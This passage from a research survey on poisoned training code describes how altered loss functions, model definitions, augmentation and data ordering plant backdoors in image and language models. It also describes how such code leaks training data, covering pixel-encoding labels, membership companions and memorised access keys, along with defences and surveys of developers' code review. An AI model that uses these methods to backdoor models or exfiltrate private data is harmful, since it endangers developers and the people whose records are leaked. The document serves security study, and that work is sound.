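Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the attack on four main tasks. In the table, backdoor accuracy is how often the model gives the attacker's answer when the input contains the trigger. The first figure in each pair is for a clean model and the second for a backdoored one.

| Main task | Trigger | Backdoor task | Main-task accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
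| Naming objects, trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
| Naming objects, fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Naming objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Naming objects, fine-tuned | A toy in the scene | Answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers | Pixel patterns | Add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
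| Counting faces | One pixel | Identify four people | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews | The name Ed Wood | Answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the object-recognition models on ImageNet, a public collection of about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained some from scratch and *fine-tuned* others, meaning that they continued training a model that somebody had already trained. One trigger was a small toy Android figure, which the altered code crudely imitated by drawing green and yellow rectangles on the training images. The researchers then tested the trigger by photographing the real toy in a zoo. An attacker can activate such a trigger by placing an object in front of the camera, without access to the image file.

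The number reader shows that a backdoor can do more than force one fixed answer. It normally returns 73 for an image of 73. One pixel pattern in the corner makes it return 10, the sum of the digits, and another makes it return 21, their product. In a system that reads amounts from cheques, either pattern would change the payment. A clean model's answer already matches the sum about 10 per cent of the time, because numbers such as 04 equal the sum of their digits.

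The face counter was the least successful. Its five possible outputs normally stand for one, two, three, four, and five or more faces. When the attacker switches off one pixel, four outputs stand for particular people and the fifth means that none of them is present. The model got 62 per cent of these cases right, compared with 4 per cent for the clean model. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider this high for a model designed to count, but someone relying on it for surveillance would be wrong more than a third of the time.

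The film-review model is the most worrying for ordinary users, because it misbehaves on text that the attacker has not written or edited. The altered code, placed in a copy of the transformers library, replaced random parts of training reviews with the name Ed Wood and labelled those reviews positive. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov show two genuine reviews that mention Wood, a director famous for bad films, while condemning another film. The clean model classed both as negative, but the backdoored model classed them as positive. The clean model's 53 per cent is not very surprising, since a fair share of reviews are positive whoever they mention. Few reviews in the test data contain the name naturally, so the 98 per cent presumably comes mostly from reviews with the name inserted.

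Apart from the face counter, every backdoor worked at least 95 per cent of the time, and no main task lost more than 0.4 points. Losses that small are hard to tell from normal variation. In another set of runs on film reviews, the accuracy of clean models ranged from 90.7 to 91.4 per cent.

### What the attack costs the victim

The second task slows the victim's training. Ordinary training runs the model forward once on each batch to get the outputs, and backward once to get the gradients. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov report that the altered code adds one forward pass and two backward passes. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, a common rule of thumb, an attacked batch takes 8 units of time, compared with 3 for a clean one. The attack also uses more memory, because each forward pass stores intermediate results until the backward pass is done.

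The attacker can reduce this extra computation by attacking only part of the training. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the object model from scratch, the altered code started the attack only after the loss had fallen below 2. The backdoor task was so much simpler than the main one that the model could learn it in the remaining steps. In a version of the film-review attack that needed less computation, the code altered one batch in ten and replaced half the examples in it. Even if each of those batches took the full 8 units, the whole run would be only about 17 per cent longer. Main-task accuracy in this version ranged from 90.4 to 91.2 per cent.

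### Other parts of the code

The loss computation is one of several places where a change can plant a backdoor. *LoneNeuron* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) plants one in the model definition, using seven added lines of code that insert an extra neuron just after the first layer of an image model. The neuron has no effect until the first layer's output contains a secret 32-bit pattern, and then it changes that output enough to force the attacker's chosen answer. An ordinary image would produce the pattern by accident about once in 4.3 billion cases. The attacker triggers the backdoor by changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice.

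The attack succeeded in 100 per cent of trials on ten combinations of model and data, and main-task accuracy did not change. Three of those models had recent designs, including vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. On speech recognition, the attack succeeded in only about 74 to 75 per cent of trials, which Liu and colleagues attribute to training the neuron only lightly.

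This attack is a weaker precedent for wide-net poisoning than its success rate suggests, because the attacker works on the finished model. He inserts the neuron, trains it on images that contain the pattern and then publishes the model with its code and weights. A developer who took only the seven extra lines and trained the model from scratch would presumably get a useless neuron, since nothing in his data would train it to respond to the pattern. The attack therefore suits someone who republishes a popular model under his own name better than someone who alters a shared training library.

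A later attack required no training. *Exploiting the Vulnerability of Large Language Models via Defense-Aware Architectural Backdoor* (2024) describes a module in the model definition that adds random noise to a language model's internal layers when a trigger appears. In tests on five text datasets, the noise made the model classify badly but did not steer it to a chosen answer.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gives the attacker more control over models that handle both text and images, such as LLaVA and Qwen3-VL. The altered model definition replaces the internal values *h* at one layer with *h* + *T*(*x*)*s*. *T*(*x*) is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, so without the trigger the model computes exactly what it did before. *s* is a fixed list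 of numbers that pushes the output towards what the attacker wants. To calculate it before release, the attacker averages the internal values over prompts that involve the wanted content and subtracts the average over prompts that do not. This requires the published model but none of the victim's data. The paper reports that the method changed answers to questions about images, weakened safety behaviour and biased search rankings.

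A change to data augmentation comes closer to the blind attack on the loss. Augmentation is the routine that randomly flips, rotates or recolours training images so that the model learns to handle variety. It processes the training examples but has no access to the model. Developers often take this routine from outside libraries. In *Augmentation Backdoors*, Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) altered one to rotate some images by 45 degrees and change their labels to the attacker's category. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, the resulting model assigned every rotated test image to the attacker's category. It classified 94.66 per cent of ordinary images correctly, compared with 94.43 per cent for a clean model.

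Changing the order of the training examples can also plant a backdoor, even when every image and label is genuine. Each update uses the gradient from one batch, which can differ greatly from the average over the whole dataset, and training relies on random order to even out these differences. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, wrote code that picks ordinary images whose combined gradient resembles that of a batch containing the trigger. Training on these images pushes the model towards the backdoor, though none of them contains the trigger. Without access to the victim's model, the attack used a separate model to estimate the gradients, and the backdoor worked 68 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 19 points between target categories.

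That was the best of three batch sizes, and the other two gave 56 and 49 per cent. A second trigger did little better than chance. Some kinds of reordering also cut the model's accuracy from about 90 per cent to below 30, which any developer would notice.

Rance and colleagues improved on this by keeping the labels correct and choosing the augmentation's random settings instead of the order. Their backdoor worked 95.77 per cent of the time, but ordinary accuracy fell by 4.7 points. In these image experiments, attacks that left the labels unchanged were less reliable or did more damage to the main task than the one that changed them. The altered loss computation avoids both problems because it makes its own examples and labels.

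### What a blind attacker has to know

A blind attacker still has to know the task and the general kind of data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that a few white pixels would be a poor trigger for photographs of the Arctic. An attacker who plans to alter a public library can often tell the task from the code. If he alters the text-classification code, for example, he knows that his victims will be classifying text.

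The attacker does not know what each user's categories mean, however. Suppose the altered code marks every text that contains a certain name as category 1. For a firm that classifies film reviews, category 1 may mean "positive". For one that sorts its post, it may mean "invoice", and the backdoor would send complaints that mention the name to the accounts department. An attacker who targets many users can therefore be fairly confident of planting some hidden behaviour, but much less confident that it will be useful to him.

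The face counter requires far more knowledge of the training data. To teach the model to identify four people, the code has to find the training photographs that show them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that it could use the images' metadata or run its own face classifier. The four people they chose each appeared in more than 90 photographs. An attacker could arrange this for a particular victim, but would be unlikely to find the same four people in strangers' data.

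The experimenters also knew more about the training than the attacker they describe would. Their code did not depend on particular examples, but they ran it on well-known public datasets, took the ImageNet settings from PyTorch's published examples and could correct the code if a run failed. Real victims would use their own settings and data unfamiliar to the attacker. A stricter test would give the altered code to consenting developers who train on private data and count how many of their models end up with a working backdoor. None of the experiments described here did this, so they show that a blind attack can work but give little idea of how often it would.

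### Larger models

The models in the original experiments were small even for their time. The film-review model had 82 million weights, while today's large language models have billions. Larger models probably have more capacity to learn a second task, but that is an inference, and evidence from large models matters more.

Li and colleagues ran the nearest direct test. Their altered model code adds a hidden training objective while the victim fine-tunes a language model on private data. They tested it mainly on a Llama model with 3 billion weights, more than 35 times the size of the film-review model, and also on models with 7 and 8 billion. In the standard set-up, they recovered more than 98 per cent of the targeted secrets exactly. Although the attack is meant to leak data, it in effect plants a backdoor, because the model outputs a secret only in reply to a query of a certain form. As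 in the earlier attack, the attacker is blind during training and the model learns a second task from a second loss.

Other research on large language models supports only part of the claim. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned model can learn to output an exact string of up to 100 characters, such as a key that the attacker knows, when a trigger appears in the request. However, the attacker in that work controlled the fine-tuning, and further fine-tuning on clean data weakened the backdoor. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) found that most attacks at the fine-tuning stage assume full access to the victim's training data, which a blind attacker lacks.

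Lack of access to a developer's systems is less of an obstacle to code poisoning than to other attacks on training, because the developer brings the attacker's code inside. Some researchers doubt that anyone outside a large developer could plant a backdoor during training. According to *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026), outsiders usually cannot get at the data or training systems behind large language models, so recent research has turned to attacks on finished models and on light customisation. The largest companies may write much of their training code themselves, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much comes from public libraries. The many smaller firms that fine-tune published models with public code are more exposed.

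Language models make the blind attacker's work easier in one respect. Nearly all of them train mainly to predict the next piece of text, and they compute the loss in much the same way whether the data come from a hospital or a law firm. The answers are words, so the attacker does not have to guess what a label such as "category 1" means. But none of these studies altered the shared loss code of a training library and then measured a backdoor in a large language model. Li and colleagues came closest, though their attack works only on developers who run model code from the attacker.

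## How altered training code makes a model leak its training data

Training on a machine with no network connection stops ordinary data theft, but poisoned training code can still store records in the model's weights. A hospital that uses such code on its patients' records releases the stored records when it puts the model into service.

Researchers have built three attacks of this kind for blind attackers. One recovers whole images and documents, one reveals only whether a given record was in the training data, and one recovers secrets such as access keys.

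### Storing pictures in labels

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) describes altered training code that exploits a model's ability to memorise. The code adds invented inputs to the training set and gives each one a label that encodes a small piece of the real data. An invented image might be black except for one pixel. Its label is unrelated to its content, so the model can only memorise the pair. The attacker, who knows how the code generates these inputs, can recreate them, submit them to the deployed model and read the data from its answers.

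How much each answer reveals depends on the number of categories. A label with two possible values carries 1 bit, and one with eight possible values carries 3 bits. The number of invented inputs that one image requires is therefore:

inputs = pixels × bits per pixel ÷ bits per label

Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. The altered code converted the images to grey and reduced the 256 possible shades to 16, so each pixel took 4 bits. With ten categories, a label can hold 3 bits, but Song and colleagues stored only 2 bits per label and used two labels for each pixel. For example, a pixel with a brightness of 183 becomes shade 11 on the reduced scale of 0 to 15, or 1011 in binary. The code splits this into 10 and 11, which are binary for 2 and 3, so it assigns one invented image to category 2 and another to category 3.

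At two invented inputs per pixel, an image takes 2,048 inputs. Storing 3 bits per label would reduce that to about 1,366. Song and colleagues report storing 25 images using 49,000 inputs. At 2,048 each, 25 images would need 51,200, so they probably rounded. Chen and Pattabiraman give 1,960 inputs per image, apparently by dividing 49,000 by 25.

By any of these figures, the method needs a lot of extra training data. The real training set had 50,000 images, and the code nearly doubled it, and presumably the training time too, to leak one image in 2,000. Accuracy fell by only 0.69 percentage points, to 92.21 per cent, and the recovered pixels were off by an average of 7.6 on the 256-shade scale. Storing 50 images took 98,000 inputs and lowered accuracy by 1.41 points.

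A model with only two categories leaks its training data more slowly. Song and colleagues trained one to classify faces as male or female and recovered 17 recognisable faces from it. The attack lowered the model's accuracy by half a percentage point and used 170,000 invented inputs, three times the number of real ones. The attacker has to submit all of them to get the faces back. Text is more compact than images, and from a model that sorts discussion posts into 20 topics, they recovered the first 100 words of 79 posts almost perfectly, using 33,000 invented inputs.

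According to Princeton CITP's *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?*, a blog post on this work, accuracy falls only slightly because the main task leaves some of the model's capacity unused. In line with this, smaller versions of one face model did their main task about as well as larger ones but memorised the invented inputs less accurately.

A single recovered medical image is a serious breach for the patient, even if only a few dozen records out of tens of thousands leak. The code can also store shorter information, such as where a photograph was taken.

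### One bit per record

*Membership inference* means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain cancer, anyone who learned that a person's scan was in the data would also learn the diagnosis. Whether a record was included takes only one bit to encode, compared with 4,096 bits for a reduced CIFAR-10 image, so an attacker can hope to find this out for every record. Chen and Pattabiraman set out to do this.

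Membership inference also works to some extent on clean models, because a model tends to be more confident about examples it trained on. Suppose an attacker scores 1,000 records that were in the training data (members) and 1,000 that were not, and labels every record above some threshold a member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, he mislabels one non-member. The true-positive rate is the share of members he labels correctly at the same threshold. On clean models, a leading attack averaged a true-positive rate of 13 per cent, or 130 of the 1,000 members.

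The attacker needs a low false-positive rate because most people are not in any given dataset. If he checked 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were members, a rate of 0.1 per cent would still produce 99 false alarms. These would be mixed with 130 correct names if the true-positive rate were 13 per cent, or 990 if it were 99 per cent.

The altered code computes a fingerprint of each training record, uses it to generate a companion image of random noise, and trains the model on both the record and the image. The model has therefore been trained on a companion only if the matching record was in the training data. An attacker with a copy of a record can test whether it was used by generating its companion, submitting it and checking how confidently the model gives the expected label.

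A first version of the attack changed only the loss computation. It identified 52.07 per cent of members at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate and raised the model's test error by 16.45 per cent. The model learned the companions' labels, which would have been enough to recover stored images. But a correct label is weak evidence of membership, because a model with ten categories would guess an unseen companion's label correctly about one time in ten. The attacker needs the model to be far more confident about companions it has memorised than about new ones.

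Chen and Pattabiraman traced the weakness to normalisation, a step in many image models that rescales the values inside the network. During training it subtracts the average of the current batch and divides by the standard deviation, which measures spread. Suppose at some layer the real images produce values that average 10 and the companions produce values that average 0, each with a standard deviation of 2. If the model normalised each group separately, both would have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In an equal mixture, the average is 5 and the standard deviation is about 5.4, so after rescaling the real images have an average of 0.93 and a standard deviation of only 0.37. Most of the spread now comes from the gap between the groups, and the differences within each group, which the model has to learn from, are much smaller than they would be if the groups were normalised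 separately.

The final version also added a separate normalisation step for the companions to the model definition. On five image datasets, with 12,500 training records each, the attack identified an average of 99.99 per cent of members. The models' accuracy fell by an average of 0.77 points and at most by 2.92. Across 13 model designs with between 1.5 and 36.5 million weights, the attack identified an average of 99.72 per cent of members. Poisoned models scored almost the same as clean ones on standard privacy audits.

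For comparison, Chen and Pattabiraman ran a data poisoning attack with the same aim, adding mislabelled examples to the training set. It identified 32 per cent of members and cut accuracy by an average of 47 points, so poisoned code was far more effective in this test than poisoned data.

The attack nearly doubled training time, from 85 to 165 minutes. A variant that replaced 30 per cent of the training examples at each step with companions took 108 minutes and still identified 99.82 per cent of members. In a model without normalisation layers, however, the true-positive rate was only 48 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a clean model of the same design. All the tests used image classifiers, so they don't show how well the method would work on language models.

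### Access keys in a language model

Li and colleagues altered model code to extract passwords, access keys, phone numbers and similar strings from the text that a firm uses for fine-tuning. A language model rarely learns such a string in ordinary training, because the string is close to random and may occur only once. The altered code searches for text that looks like a secret, pairs each match with a query that the attacker can reconstruct later, and trains the model on the pair several times. In one test, removing the repetition cut the attack's success rate from 99.75 per cent to zero.

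The main tests used LoRA to fine-tune the Llama model with 3 billion weights. LoRA saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. A recovery counted as a success only if the model returned every character correctly and gave a correct check value, which lets the attacker tell a memorised secret from an invented one.

| Task | Training examples | Planted secrets | Recovered exactly | Change in task score |
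|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | About 6,500 | About 170 | 98.38% | −1.0% |
| Answering medical questions | 12,000 | About 400 | 100% | −2.4% |
| Writing email subject lines | 14,436 | About 850 | 99.08% | −2.9% |

The altered code let an attacker recover between 98.78 and 100 per cent of the secrets from three larger models. Training with it took 13.8 per cent longer. An existing attack that poisons the published weights instead of the code recovered none of the secrets in the main tests.

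A limitation of the experiment is that the secrets were fake. Li and colleagues generated them with software and inserted them in plausible places, such as the signature of an email. The secrets made up about 0.37 per cent of the text, to match the natural share of private data in the email collection. Li and colleagues also cite a 2024 South Korean inspection that found real national identity numbers and credit-card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

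The researchers tested the search for secrets on real secrets, but not the later steps. In 18,302 genuine emails from the energy company Enron, the code found 98.86 per cent of the sensitive passages, and about 88 per cent of the passages it flagged were sensitive. For passwords and access keys, only 27 per cent of the passages it flagged were genuine.

False alarms, strings that merely look like keys, matter because they take up space in the model that real secrets could use. When Li and colleagues raised the share of secrets in the medical data to 0.68 per cent, the model with 3 billion weights returned 67 per cent of them, and at 0.82 per cent it returned only 17 per cent. A model with 8 billion weights returned 85 and 47 per cent at the same shares. A collection full of false alarms might therefore defeat the attack on a small model. The main result of 98 per cent applies to a moderate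 number of well-formed secrets, and nobody has yet shown the same result from start to finish on secrets that a real firm left in its data.

The objection is weaker against the other two attacks, which leaked records from the datasets themselves. Those datasets were public stand-ins for private ones, but the attack code did not require public data.

### What the attacker needs afterwards

Each of these attackers has to be able to query the finished model. Song and colleagues' attack uses only the category that the model returns, but it takes thousands of queries per image, so a per-customer query limit would make it very slow. Li and colleagues' attack uses only the model's text output and about one query per secret. They calculate that roughly 880 queries would recover some 850 secrets from a model trained on eight processors. A service that watches for long runs of similar requests might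 still detect the attack.

Chen and Pattabiraman's attack needs only one query per record, but the attacker must have an exact copy of the record. Changing one pixel gives a completely different fingerprint, so a cropped or re-saved scan would not work. The attack therefore suits somebody who already has the file and wants to know where it was used. It also normally relies on the model's confidence scores. When a defence scrambled the scores but kept their order, the attack still identified 91 per cent of the training records, but the attacker first had to study the model's answers on records he already knew were or were not in the training data.

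These requirements rule out many victims. An outsider cannot query a model that only a hospital's own staff can use, or submit a computer-generated image to a model that accepts images only from a camera on a production line. Any attacker who spreads poisoned code without choosing specific targets must also find the victims. This may be easiest in the attack on language models, where a recognisable reply to one prepared query would probably identify a victim.

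If the developer publishes the weights, the attacker can download them instead of sending queries, and can recover far more data. In the taxi firm's model, changing the weight from 3 to 3.0004217 alters the fare for a 10-kilometre trip by less than half a cent, but the last four digits could be part of a passenger's phone number. Song and colleagues did the same in binary, with code that trained a text classifier normally and then overwrote the least significant 22 of the 32 bits in each of its 2.6 million weights. Those bits, about 57 million in total, held 70 per cent of the training text in compressed form, and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed.

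The owner could destroy this hidden text without reducing the model's accuracy by replacing the bits that store it with random ones before publishing the model. Song and colleagues also describe two methods that change the loss computation to store data in the size or sign of the weights. Replacing the same bits would not remove data stored in the signs.

An attacker in federated learning has similar access to the weights. Gong and colleagues report recovering nearly 512 small images, or 64 larger ones, in a single attack.

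### Limits on memorisation

All three attacks on deployed models depend on memorisation, so a training method that prevents it should stop them. Privacy methods that try to prevent it by adding a term to the loss or softening the labels do not help, because the attacker can apply them to the real records and not to the companions. Chen and Pattabiraman built their attack into one such method, SELENA, and still identified 99.73 per cent of members.

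They also tested more general limits on a CIFAR-10 model. Dropout, listed in the table, randomly switches off part of the network at each training step.

| Limit | Members identified at 0.1% false positives | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 88% accuracy |
| Stop after 75 of 200 passes over the data | Over 90% | 87% accuracy |
| Stop after 50 passes | 36% | 80% accuracy |
| Stop after 30 passes | 11% | 70% accuracy |
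| Dropout of 10% | 99.99% | Accuracy 1 point lower |
| Dropout of 50% | 72% | Test error 56% higher |
| Strict limit on each example's gradient | 4.7% | Accuracy 14 points lower |

Every setting that substantially weakened the attack also made the model much worse at its task. Against a model with only 0.57 million weights, the attack identified 45 per cent of the members of the training set, but even a clean model of that size made at least 23 per cent more errors than larger ones.

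The last row of the table uses half of a method called differentially private training. The full method limits the length of each example's gradient and then adds random noise, so that no single record can have much influence on the result. The strength of this guarantee is set by a number, ε (epsilon). Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from a very small allowance. At ε = 4 this factor is about 55, which is a loose bound, but such methods often protect better in practice than the bound guarantees.

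Li and colleagues found that training with differential privacy at ε = 4 reduced the recovery of secrets to zero. But when the model needed fine-tuning to learn its task, this method also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning. The zero recovery rate is an experimental result, and the mathematical guarantee of differential privacy may not cover this attack. The guarantee assumes that each record affects only its own gradient, but the altered code stores secrets and trains on them again alongside later records.

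Hostile model code could also detect differential privacy software and disable it during training. Li and colleagues raise this possibility but report no test of it. A developer relying on differential privacy would have to keep the software out of the model code's reach, which is difficult when both run in the same Python program.

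## How often developers check the code they obtain

The attacks described so far work only if nobody spots the altered lines in time. The main evidence on whether users read the code they obtain is a survey that Liu and colleagues ran alongside their work on the LoneNeuron backdoor. Most respondents do not routinely read the code of models they obtain from others. The survey did not ask about training libraries, so it is weaker evidence about those.

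### A survey of 400 people

Liu and colleagues collected 400 survey responses from four groups in five months. Authors at leading machine-learning, artificial intelligence and computer vision conferences gave 199, and authors at major security conferences gave 35. Another 91 came from practitioners, who were either industrial members of an AI research centre or people who contribute to machine-learning projects on GitHub and do not describe themselves as academics. Students in four classes at three research universities gave the other 75. The recruiting emails did not name the senders because the paper was due for anonymous review.

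Of the 400 people, 376 had used models from the internet or other third parties. The key question began "With a deep learning model obtained from the Internet or third-party, I usually", and respondents could tick any of seven endings. The table shows the share of those 376 users who ticked each of four endings. The last column pools the raw counts.

| Answer | Researchers (186) | Practitioners (87) | Students (72) | Security researchers (31) | All (376) |
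|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manually examine the code | 44.6% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 54.8% | 35.4% |
| Validate its accuracy on a dataset | 73.7% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 67.7% | 66.2% |
| Check it with a scanning tool | 9.1% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 9.7% | 8.2% |
| Adopt it without verification | 22.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 35.5% | 29.0% |

Across the four groups, 243 of the 376 users, or about 65 per cent, do not examine the code. Chen and Pattabiraman cite the survey for the finding that an average of more than 64 per cent use external code without inspecting it. This matches both the overall percentage and the simple average of the four groups' percentages.

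The figure is probably too low for the non-experts Chen and Pattabiraman have in mind, because half of the 376 users were published machine-learning researchers. Among the 159 practitioners and students, 126 (about four in five) did not examine the code.

Accuracy tests were nearly twice as common as reading the code. Users therefore rely most on accuracy tests, but the backdoored models in the earlier experiments were almost as accurate as clean ones.

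### Limits of the survey

The biggest limitation is that respondents answered questions about models, and Chen and Pattabiraman's phrase "external code" is broader than that. The question about checks mentioned only models from the internet or third parties, and another question listed models downloaded from the internet separately from those that come with libraries such as torchvision. A developer who looks carefully through a stranger's repository may install PyTorch without opening any of its files.

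"Manually examine the code" could also mean a brief look. *TrustSECO* (2021), an interview study of how software experts choose packages, found that they valued open source code partly because a "global scan" gives an idea of its quality and purpose. Someone who skims a file to learn how to call the model could honestly choose this answer, but would be unlikely to notice an extra term in a loss function.

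The word "usually" causes an error in the other direction, because a developer who reads one repository in ten would not tick the box. Yet a few such readers might be enough to expose a change in a public library.

The answers are also self-reported, and people may overstate how careful they are when asked about good practice. Of the 31 security researchers, 11 ticked "adopt it without verification" and 21 ticked "validate its accuracy", so at least one ticked both and evidently read the options loosely.

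Liu and colleagues give a margin of error of 7 percentage points for researchers and 10 for practitioners. The same calculation for 31 security researchers gives about 18 points, so the true share who examine code could be between 37 and 72 per cent. These margins assume a random sample, but people who answer an unsolicited email about how they use models may care more about the subject than those who ignore it. The survey also did not seek out the least involved users, such as hospital staff who run one command on their own scans. Its practitioners were mostly people who write public machine-learning code, so it may overstate how much code ordinary users read.

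Finally, the survey appeared in 2022, before developers could routinely ask a coding assistant to go through a repository and explain it. The survey had no answer option for this kind of check. But a developer whose assistant picks and installs a package may never look at it. None of the newer surveys described below measured either habit.

### Newer surveys of model users

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 who use such models in applications on GitHub. One question was how they verify their base model, meaning the model from which theirs derives.

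| Way of verifying a base model | Publishers (50) | Users (95) |
|---|---|---|
| Tags, model cards and other platform information | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| Reputation of the organisation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Only 14 of the 95 users and 12 of the 50 publishers inspected the model itself. These shares are close to the 22 per cent of practitioners who said they examined code in the earlier survey, but the two questions differ too much to show a trend. Ajibode and colleagues asked about verification as part of tracing where a model came from, and combined audits and weight inspection in one answer. Some of the 14 users may have inspected only the weights, from which they could learn nothing about the training code.

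This sample is also small and self-selected. Ajibode and colleagues sent about 2,500 invitations and received 145 usable responses, roughly 6 per cent. But they documented their recruitment better than the 2022 survey did, and their responses date from April and May 2026. Two surveys with different samples and questions both found that only a minority of developers inspect the code directly, so the first result is less likely to be an accident of recruitment.

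*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) asked 62 people how comfortable they would feel running scripts that load shared models. Visible security features affected their answers. However, the study measured how safe people felt, and someone who feels uneasy may still run the script without reading it.

### Choosing and updating packages

Most training code reaches developers as packages. Research on how developers handle packages extends well beyond machine learning, and much of it concerns npm, the JavaScript registry, whose users may differ from people who train models.

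*What are the characteristics of highly-selected packages?* (2022) asked npm developers what they look for in a new package. The number of downloads ranked second in importance, and the absence of known vulnerabilities in the package's dependencies ranked fourth. Developers also looked at stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. A developer can check all of these without opening the code. These checks offer poor protection when someone alters a library that is already popular, because the new release is listed with the downloads and stars the library had before the change.

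A later survey, *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026), asked how often developers update or audit their dependencies. The most common answer was "Monthly", with 15 responses (20 per cent). Another 14 answered "Never", and 14 more described routines that depend on events, such as a warning from an automated tool. The question covered both updates and audits, and npm developers can run an "audit" with a single command that compares their packages with a list of known flaws. The monthly answers therefore do not show that anyone reads the code every month.

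Fifty-one of the same developers, or 68 per cent, had stopped using a dependency because of a security concern. The most common reason they gave was that its maintainers had abandoned or deprecated it. Other reasons were unpatched flaws and unresponsive maintainers. Developers can usually learn about such problems from the project's page or a public warning.

*Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (Williams and Migues, 2025) reports interviews held in 2022 and 2023 with 61 practitioners at nine large companies in the United States and Europe. All nine had mature software security groups and were working on the risks of outside code. Williams and Migues scored each company on 73 tasks, from 0 for a task it had not started to 1 for one it had fully adopted.

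The companies averaged 0.97 for using automated scanning tools, but only 0.23 across five tasks for choosing outside components carefully. A score of 0.25 means that a company has begun to try something out. They scored 0.14 for preventing developers from bypassing the vetting process. Williams and Migues conclude that developers could generally bring in whatever dependencies they wanted. Some of the companies did not screen a new component until the production build, when automated tools checked it.

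These scores measure company procedures, and an engineer might read a package even when no rule requires it. They also predate the large package hijackings of 2026, which may have led some companies to tighten their rules. But the nine companies were chosen as leaders in the field, so a typical firm in those years probably vetted outside code less strictly.

### Review before release

A user who never reads a package's code may still be safe if somebody else read the changes before release. In *Are your dependencies code reviewed?*, Imtiaz and Williams (2022) measured how often a second person reviews or accepts a change. Their tool traces each changed line in a release back to the project's GitHub repository and checks for signs that somebody other than the author reviewed or accepted it. At the end of 2021 they collected the latest ten updates of the 1,000 most downloaded packages in each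 of four registries. The tool could analyse about 70 per cent of the PyPI updates, from nearly 800 packages.

In the median PyPI update, a second person had handled 52.7 per cent of the changed lines. The median update changed about 77 lines, so an update with both median values would contain about 36 lines that only their author had handled. A second person had handled every changed line in 24 per cent of updates and none in 30 per cent. About one package in five had every changed line handled by a second person in all the updates studied, and slightly more had none handled in any update.

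These figures probably overstate how much code a second person reads. Across the four registries, 60 per cent of the changes that counted as reviewed had a review recorded in GitHub's review tool. The other 40 per cent counted because a different account had merged or committed the change, which takes one click. But the figures also miss changes that colleagues discussed only in person, because those discussions leave no trace on GitHub.

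Imtiaz and Williams suggest that maintainers of small projects review outsiders' code but not their own. If so, at least one person will read an altered loss function that a stranger proposes, but there may be no review if an attacker adds it through a stolen maintainer account.

The figures cover popular packages of every kind, and the largest machine-learning projects may well do better than the median. Packages from organisations such as Google tended to have complete coverage in every update. NumPy, the numerical library that much machine-learning software depends on, had updates with more than 90 per cent coverage. Specialised training libraries and research repositories with one or two maintainers have fewer people to review code.

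A mismatch between a package and its public source, one warning sign in the LiteLLM attacks, also looks less reliable in light of the study. Imtiaz and Williams found that 34 per cent of PyPI updates contained files with no counterpart in the repository, often for innocent reasons. Nearly half of these files were machine-generated C and C++ headers, and about 7 per cent were compiled programs, which a developer cannot read as ordinary source code. Popular frameworks such as TensorFlow ship their core in compiled form, so even a diligent user who opens the installed package can read only part of the code that will run.

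Unexplained lines inside a file that does exist in the repository were much rarer, appearing in about 8 per cent of PyPI updates. In half of those updates, the lines were in a file that only records the version. If somebody ran a line-by-line comparison, an altered loss function would therefore still stand out.

### Audits, bounties and alert users

Some people examine machine-learning software closely, and organisations occasionally pay them to do it. Korczynski and Korczynski, of the security firm Ada Logics, describe an audit, begun in late 2024, of 25 widely used open-source AI projects. The projects ranged from platforms for training and deploying models to agents built on language models. The auditors looked for conventional flaws and flaws specific to AI.

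Other published audits cover software that is peripheral to training. *SafeTensors* (2023), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a two-week security review of a file format for storing weights. Hugging Face also hired the firm to audit Gradio 5, a library for building web interfaces. Trail of Bits' audit of ExecuTorch, which runs finished PyTorch models on phones and other devices, mainly found problems with how the software validates data. OSTIF, a fund that organises reviews of open-source software, reports that the auditors had a limited scope and thought the project would benefit from a review of all its components.

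These examples show that some machine-learning code is audited. They are only a sample of published audits, and companies may commission others that they keep private. But an audit of a file format or a web interface offers no assurance about a loss function. An audit also examines only one version of the code, and an attacker can alter the next. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026) reports that participants in an industry meeting wanted platforms such as Google or GitHub to publish sets of vetted and audited libraries, which would spare small teams some of the work of evaluating dependencies.

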